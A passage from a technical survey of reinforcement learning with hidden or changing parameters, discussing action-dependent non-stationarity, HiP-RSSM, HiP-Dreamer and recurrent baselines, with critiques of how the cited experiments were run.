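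### When the agent's actions change the parameter

If $\theta$ is exogenous, an agent that knows its value doesn't need to consider how $\theta$ will change after the episode. In a DP-MDP, such an agent can treat every episode as a separate problem, because its actions don't affect later episodes. This is why latent-conditioned policies such as LILAC's can train on one episode at a time.

Chandak, Shankar and colleagues (2023), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments*, give an example where that reasoning fails. A robot does one job a day. It earns 8 if it walks and 10 if it runs, but running wears out the motors and reduces the rewards for both on all later days. Suppose that each day of running cuts them by 5 percent. Over 20 days the totals are:

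| Plan | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Run every day | 128.3 |
| Walk every day | 160.0 |
| Walk for 15 days, then run for 5 | 165.2 |

The last plan is the best possible. However worn the motors are, running earns 25 percent more than walking on any single day, so an agent that treats the wear as an outside influence runs every day. It would still do so if it knew the exact state of the motors each morning. Better inference would not help, because the agent's mistake is in its planning.

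The correct plan treats $\theta$ like any other state that actions can change:

$$V(s, \theta) = \max_a \Big( R(s, a, \theta) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a, \theta) \sum_{\theta'} p(\theta' \mid \theta, a)\, V(s', \theta') \Big)$$

Here the action appears inside $p$. If $\theta$ is also hidden, the agent has to plan over beliefs about it, and an action has three effects: it changes the visible state, reveals something about $\theta$, and alters $\theta$. Choi and colleagues had already noted in 1999 that if actions affect the mode, an MDP should replace the Markov chain that governs the modes.

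Past data also mislead in this setting. Suppose the robot ran on each of the first four days. Walking would have earned 8, 7.6, 7.22 and 6.86 on those days, and a straight line through these values gives 6.47 for the fifth day and less for every day after it. Prognosticator, the algorithm that extends such trends into the future, would predict that walking will keep getting worse. But running caused the decline, so if the robot switched to walking on the fifth day, it would earn 6.52 that day and on every later day it walked.

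Chandak and colleagues address this with an algorithm, OPEN, that reweights recorded data to estimate what a policy would have earned in a past episode, and what it would have earned in the next episode had it been used in both. OPEN then fits a rule that predicts a policy's next return from its last one, and applies the rule repeatedly. It needs no model of $\theta$, but it assumes that a policy's current return is enough to predict its next one, given which policy the agent runs in between. This holds in the robot example, because the return from walking reveals the state of the motors. OPEN often predicted future returns significantly better than earlier methods, even when the change was purely passive.

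One could instead chain all the episodes into a single POMDP. Chandak and colleagues accept that this is equivalent but doubt that it is practical. Methods for a single endless task generally assume that the agent can return to every state, but an agent can't return to when its motors were new, or to the public health conditions of a past decade.

Planning can be hard even when the agent knows exactly how its actions move the hidden state. Choi, Sattar and colleagues (2025), in *Explore-then-Commit for Nonstationary Linear Bandits with Latent Dynamics*, study a simple case:

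$$r_t = u_t^\top C x_t + \text{noise}, \qquad x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + \text{noise}$$

The action $u_t$ is a list of numbers between −1 and 1, and $x_t$ is a hidden state such as a user's current tastes. The agent sees only the rewards. If $B$ were zero, actions would not affect $x$, and an agent that knew $x_t$ could choose the best action at each step separately by matching the sign of each entry of $Cx_t$. When $B$ is not zero, a recommendation that brings little reward now may shift the user's tastes in a way that increases later rewards, so the agent has to plan the whole sequence of actions together. Finding the best sequence is NP-hard even for an agent that knows $A$, $B$ and $C$.

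Their algorithm acts at random for $H$ steps, estimates how past actions affect the present reward, and then commits to a good sequence for the rest of the $T$ steps. The reward lost in the random phase is proportional to $H$. The estimation error shrinks as $1/\sqrt{H}$ and lowers the reward over the remaining steps, so the total loss is of the order $H + T/\sqrt{H}$. This is smallest when $H$ is of the order $T^{2/3}$, so the total loss grows as $T^{2/3}$ and the loss per step shrinks towards zero. The loss is measured against the best sequence chosen in advance, and an agent that adjusted its actions to the rewards it received could do better than that sequence.

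### Hidden state and hidden parameter together

In a HiP-MDP, $\theta$ is the only thing the agent cannot see. Many robots have both a hidden parameter and other hidden state, like the cup whose liquid sloshes. Shaj, Büchler and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Parameter Recurrent State Space Models For Changing Dynamics Scenarios*, built a prediction model with a place for each. A hidden state $x_t$ changes at every step, while an embedding $w$ stays fixed for a short segment of the trajectory. The expected next state is

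$$\bar{x}_{t} = A_{t-1}\, x_{t-1} + g(a_t) + f(w)$$

where $g$ and $f$ are learned functions and $A_{t-1}$ depends on the current state estimate. The model, HiP-RSSM, updates its beliefs in three stages:

1. It reads the last $N$ transitions. An encoder turns each one into a normal estimate of $w$, and the model multiplies the estimates together, so that their precisions add as they did for the pushed cart.
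2. It predicts the next hidden state with the formula above.
3. It corrects the prediction when the next observation arrives, by the same rule as a Kalman filter.

It infers a new $w$ for the next segment, so it can follow changes over a long trajectory without a rule for how $w$ evolves.

Shaj and colleagues compared the model with others on three robots. Four of the models have a task variable, a recurrent state, both or neither, so comparing them helps separate the effects of the two. The table gives the root-mean-square prediction errors.

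| Model | Task variable | Recurrent state | Arm with air-driven muscles (×10⁻³) | Arm with varying loads (×10⁻⁴) | Wheeled robot on slopes (×10⁻⁵) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiP-RSSM | yes | yes | 2.30 | 2.83 | 2.96 |
| Recurrent Kalman network | no | yes | 3.09 | 3.39 | 7.17 |
| Neural process | yes | no | 5.53 | 2.77 | 4.57 |
| Feed-forward network | no | no | 8.15 | 3.31 | 8.72 |

The air-driven arm played table tennis, and its response depends on how it moved before. The recurrent state made the larger difference for this arm, though adding a task variable reduced the error by another quarter. The second arm carried six different loads, two of which appeared only in the test. Its joint angles and speeds nearly determine what happens next, so the recurrent state didn't help and all the improvement came from the task variable. For the wheeled robot, simulated on uneven ground, the recurrent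 state and the task variable each helped, and using both worked best.

When the experimenters removed half of the observations, error on the wheeled robot rose to 6.15 for HiP-RSSM, 14.66 for the recurrent Kalman network, and 51.21 for an LSTM, a standard recurrent network.

The comparison may favour HiP-RSSM, which received the $N$ transitions before each segment as evidence about the task. Shaj and colleagues state in the main text that the neural process received the same transitions, but they do not state this for the recurrent models. If the recurrent models started each segment without them, part of HiP-RSSM's lead comes from having seen more data. The experiments tested only prediction, without rewards or control.

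Their formulas also contain an approximation that shows how a parameter differs from ordinary state. The prediction step treats the beliefs about $x_{t-1}$ and $w$ as independent, although they are dependent because the same $w$ has influenced every earlier state in the segment.

In the pushed-cart example, the agent's belief about $\theta$ has a variance of 0.034 after one full push. Suppose the agent then makes ten more full pushes without observing the cart. The same error in $\theta$ affects all ten moves, so its contribution to the final position is multiplied by 10 and its contribution to the variance by 100. The total variance is 100 × 0.034 + 10 × 0.04 ≈ 3.85. An agent that treated the error as independent at each step would calculate 10 × 0.034 + 10 × 0.04 ≈ 0.74. It would therefore expect a standard deviation of about 0.9 metres, when the true value is almost 2 metres.

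Random disturbances partly cancel out over time, but a wrong belief about a constant pushes every prediction in the same direction. Shaj and colleagues trained their model to minimise the error of its average prediction, which only weakly penalises inaccurate uncertainty estimates.

### A direct test with a world model

Shaj and colleagues left rewards and control to later work. Gospodinov, Shaj and colleagues (2024) added both in *Adaptive World Models* and called the result a HiP-POMDP, in which the task variable can affect the transitions, the observations and the reward. Their experiment comes closest to a direct test of whether an agent benefits from a separate task variable, because they ran one existing agent with and without the variable.

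The agent is Dreamer, which learns a world model with a recurrent hidden state and trains its policy on trajectories simulated by that model. HiP-Dreamer, the version with a task variable, adds an encoder that takes the last 20 transitions, including their rewards, and outputs a normal distribution over a 20-dimensional embedding. The world model, the policy and the critic all receive a sample from this distribution. An oracle version receives the true task instead of the embedding. The robots were simulated, the agents observed joint positions and speeds rather than images, and each curve averages ten random seeds.

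The results depend on what changed:

- **Dynamics.** HiP-Dreamer did better than plain Dreamer when random torques disturbed a half-cheetah's joints and when a hopper's body parts changed in mass, especially if the change came within an episode. In other tests, with wind, a dead motor or changed friction, the two agents performed about the same.
- **Rewards.** When the target speed or the required skill changed, plain Dreamer failed in every test. HiP-Dreamer coped with most of them.
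- **Both at once.** Plain Dreamer did poorly and HiP-Dreamer adapted.

This result is weaker evidence than it looks for using a separate variable when rewards change, because the two agents did not have the same information. HiP-Dreamer's encoder reads past rewards. Both agents compute their recurrent state from past states, actions and observations, and Gospodinov and colleagues do not mention giving past rewards to the baseline. Dreamer does learn to predict rewards during training, but that does not by itself give it past rewards to use while it acts.

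If only the target speed changes, an agent that doesn't observe its rewards can't find out the target, like the agent in the row of five squares. The targets ranged from −6 to 6 metres per second. If they were uniformly distributed and the penalty were the distance from the target, such an agent could do no better than stand still and miss the target by 3 metres per second on average. Plain Dreamer doesn't take rewards as input, so it would have failed at these tasks with or without a separate task variable.

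A further experiment fits this explanation. Gospodinov and colleagues suspected that Dreamer's training gave too little weight to predicting rewards, so they increased it, but performance got worse. They suggest that the agent overfitted to the rewards in each batch of data, as one would expect if its inputs contained no information for predicting them.

A fair comparison would add the last reward to Dreamer's observations. Without that comparison, the evidence for the variable itself comes from the tests with changed dynamics, where the baseline's observations included everything relevant. The gains in those tests were clear in some cases and close to zero in others. The oracle was not a reliable upper bound either. HiP-Dreamer sometimes beat it, and it learned more slowly than plain Dreamer when several dynamics changed together, so small differences between these curves mean little.

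HiP-Dreamer failed when the half-cheetah's target speed changed every 200 steps. Gospodinov and colleagues suspect that the agent revises its belief too slowly because the encoder gives old transitions as much weight as new ones. This can only be part of the reason, since the window holds just 20 transitions and the old ones soon drop out.

The training procedure may matter more. The agent infers one embedding from 20 transitions and uses it for the next 50, which assumes the task stays constant for all 70 steps. If the task changes every 200 steps, about a third of these stretches contain a change, and in those the world model learns to connect rewards with the wrong task. The assumption that $\theta$ is constant is therefore false for much of the training data, even though it nearly always holds from one step to the next.

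### The case for generic memory

A recurrent network can in principle do everything an explicit belief does. For the pushed cart, the belief after any number of pushes depends on two sums, $\sum a_t^2$ and $\sum a_t \Delta_t$, which a network with two memory cells could store. A designer who uses a separate task variable builds two facts into the model, that the order of the pushes does not matter and that the memory should be cleared when a new cart arrives. A generic network has to learn both from data.

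Researchers long reported that generic networks learned this badly. Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov (2021), in *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs*, suspected that the networks had been poorly set up. They tuned a recurrent agent with no explicit belief and no model of the dynamics, and it did at least as well as specialised methods on 18 of 21 environments from those methods' own papers.

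Several of these environments are hidden-parameter problems:

- In two tasks with a hidden goal or wind, the recurrent agent beat a version of *VariBAD* that learns from stored experience.
- In the half-cheetah task with two possible directions, it beat the original *VariBAD*, but it did worse than *VariBAD* when an ant or a humanoid had to run in an unknown direction.
- On robots with unknown density and friction, it beat a method designed to protect against the worst case, even when Ni and colleagues scored only the worst tenth of the tasks.

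The recurrent agent's losses to *VariBAD* on the ant and the humanoid may have nothing to do with memory. It used a learning algorithm that reuses old data, and on those two robots such algorithms do worse than *VariBAD*'s even when the agent sees everything. Some of the recurrent agent's wins may also be due to a better basic algorithm. Isolating the effect of the task variable would require keeping the algorithm the same, as Gospodinov and colleagues did, and giving both agents the same inputs, which they apparently did not do.

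Ni and colleagues traced the earlier failures to particular design choices. When the policy and the critic shared one recurrent network, the critic's much larger training signal overwhelmed the policy's, and the agent failed to learn even simple tasks that it could learn with separate networks. Adding past rewards to the agent's input also raised the return from 982 to 1,345 on a walking robot whose speeds were hidden, probably because the reward gives a clue to the robot's forward speed. This supports the suspicion that plain Dreamer's problem was a missing input more than a missing task variable.

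The tuning weakens the result somewhat. For each benchmark, Ni and colleagues report the one configuration that did best across its environments, and the best configuration varied. For example, having the network learn from 400 past steps at a time instead of 64 improved the return from −85.2 to −74.6 when a half-cheetah had to find a hidden target speed. Reducing the number of steps to 5 raised a hopper's success rate on unfamiliar dynamics from 29 to 42 percent.

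The hidden parameter stays constant throughout each episode in both tasks, so in theory, long memory should help in both. A designer who uses generic memory avoids assumptions about $\theta$ but has to find settings such as memory length by trial and error. The agent also took 17.5 times as long to train as the worst-case method for the same number of simulated steps.

In all the hidden-parameter tasks in this comparison, $\theta$ neither carried over from one episode to the next nor changed within one. SeCBAD and BAPR both outperformed recurrent agents when the task changed within an episode, but those results don't show how a recurrent agent tuned as carefully as Ni and colleagues' would have performed. Xie and colleagues studied changes between episodes, but did not test LILAC against an agent with a general memory that lasts across episodes.

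In *Continual Learning In Environments With Polynomial Mixing Times*, Riemer, Raparthy and colleagues (2021) split the state into a task and a position within the task. They point out that continual-learning agents generally struggle whether or not they see task labels, and attribute part of this to the mixing time, which is roughly how long the agent must act before its starting point stops mattering.

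Suppose two modes alternate, and each ends with probability 0.01 per step. The mixing time, usually defined as the number of steps until the chance of being in either mode is within 0.25 of its long-run value, is about 35 steps. If each mode ends with probability 0.001, the mixing time is about 347 steps. Riemer and colleagues prove that the mixing time must grow polynomially as such problems get larger, and in Atari games they found that it rose with the number of tasks and the length of each one.

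An agent that updates its policy on a shorter stretch of experience judges the policy mostly by the current task. The update may damage what the agent learned for other tasks, as when the taxi driver forgets by evening how to handle the morning rush. Knowing $\theta$ lets the agent store its experience of each task separately, but it still has to experience all the tasks before it can measure a policy's long-run performance.
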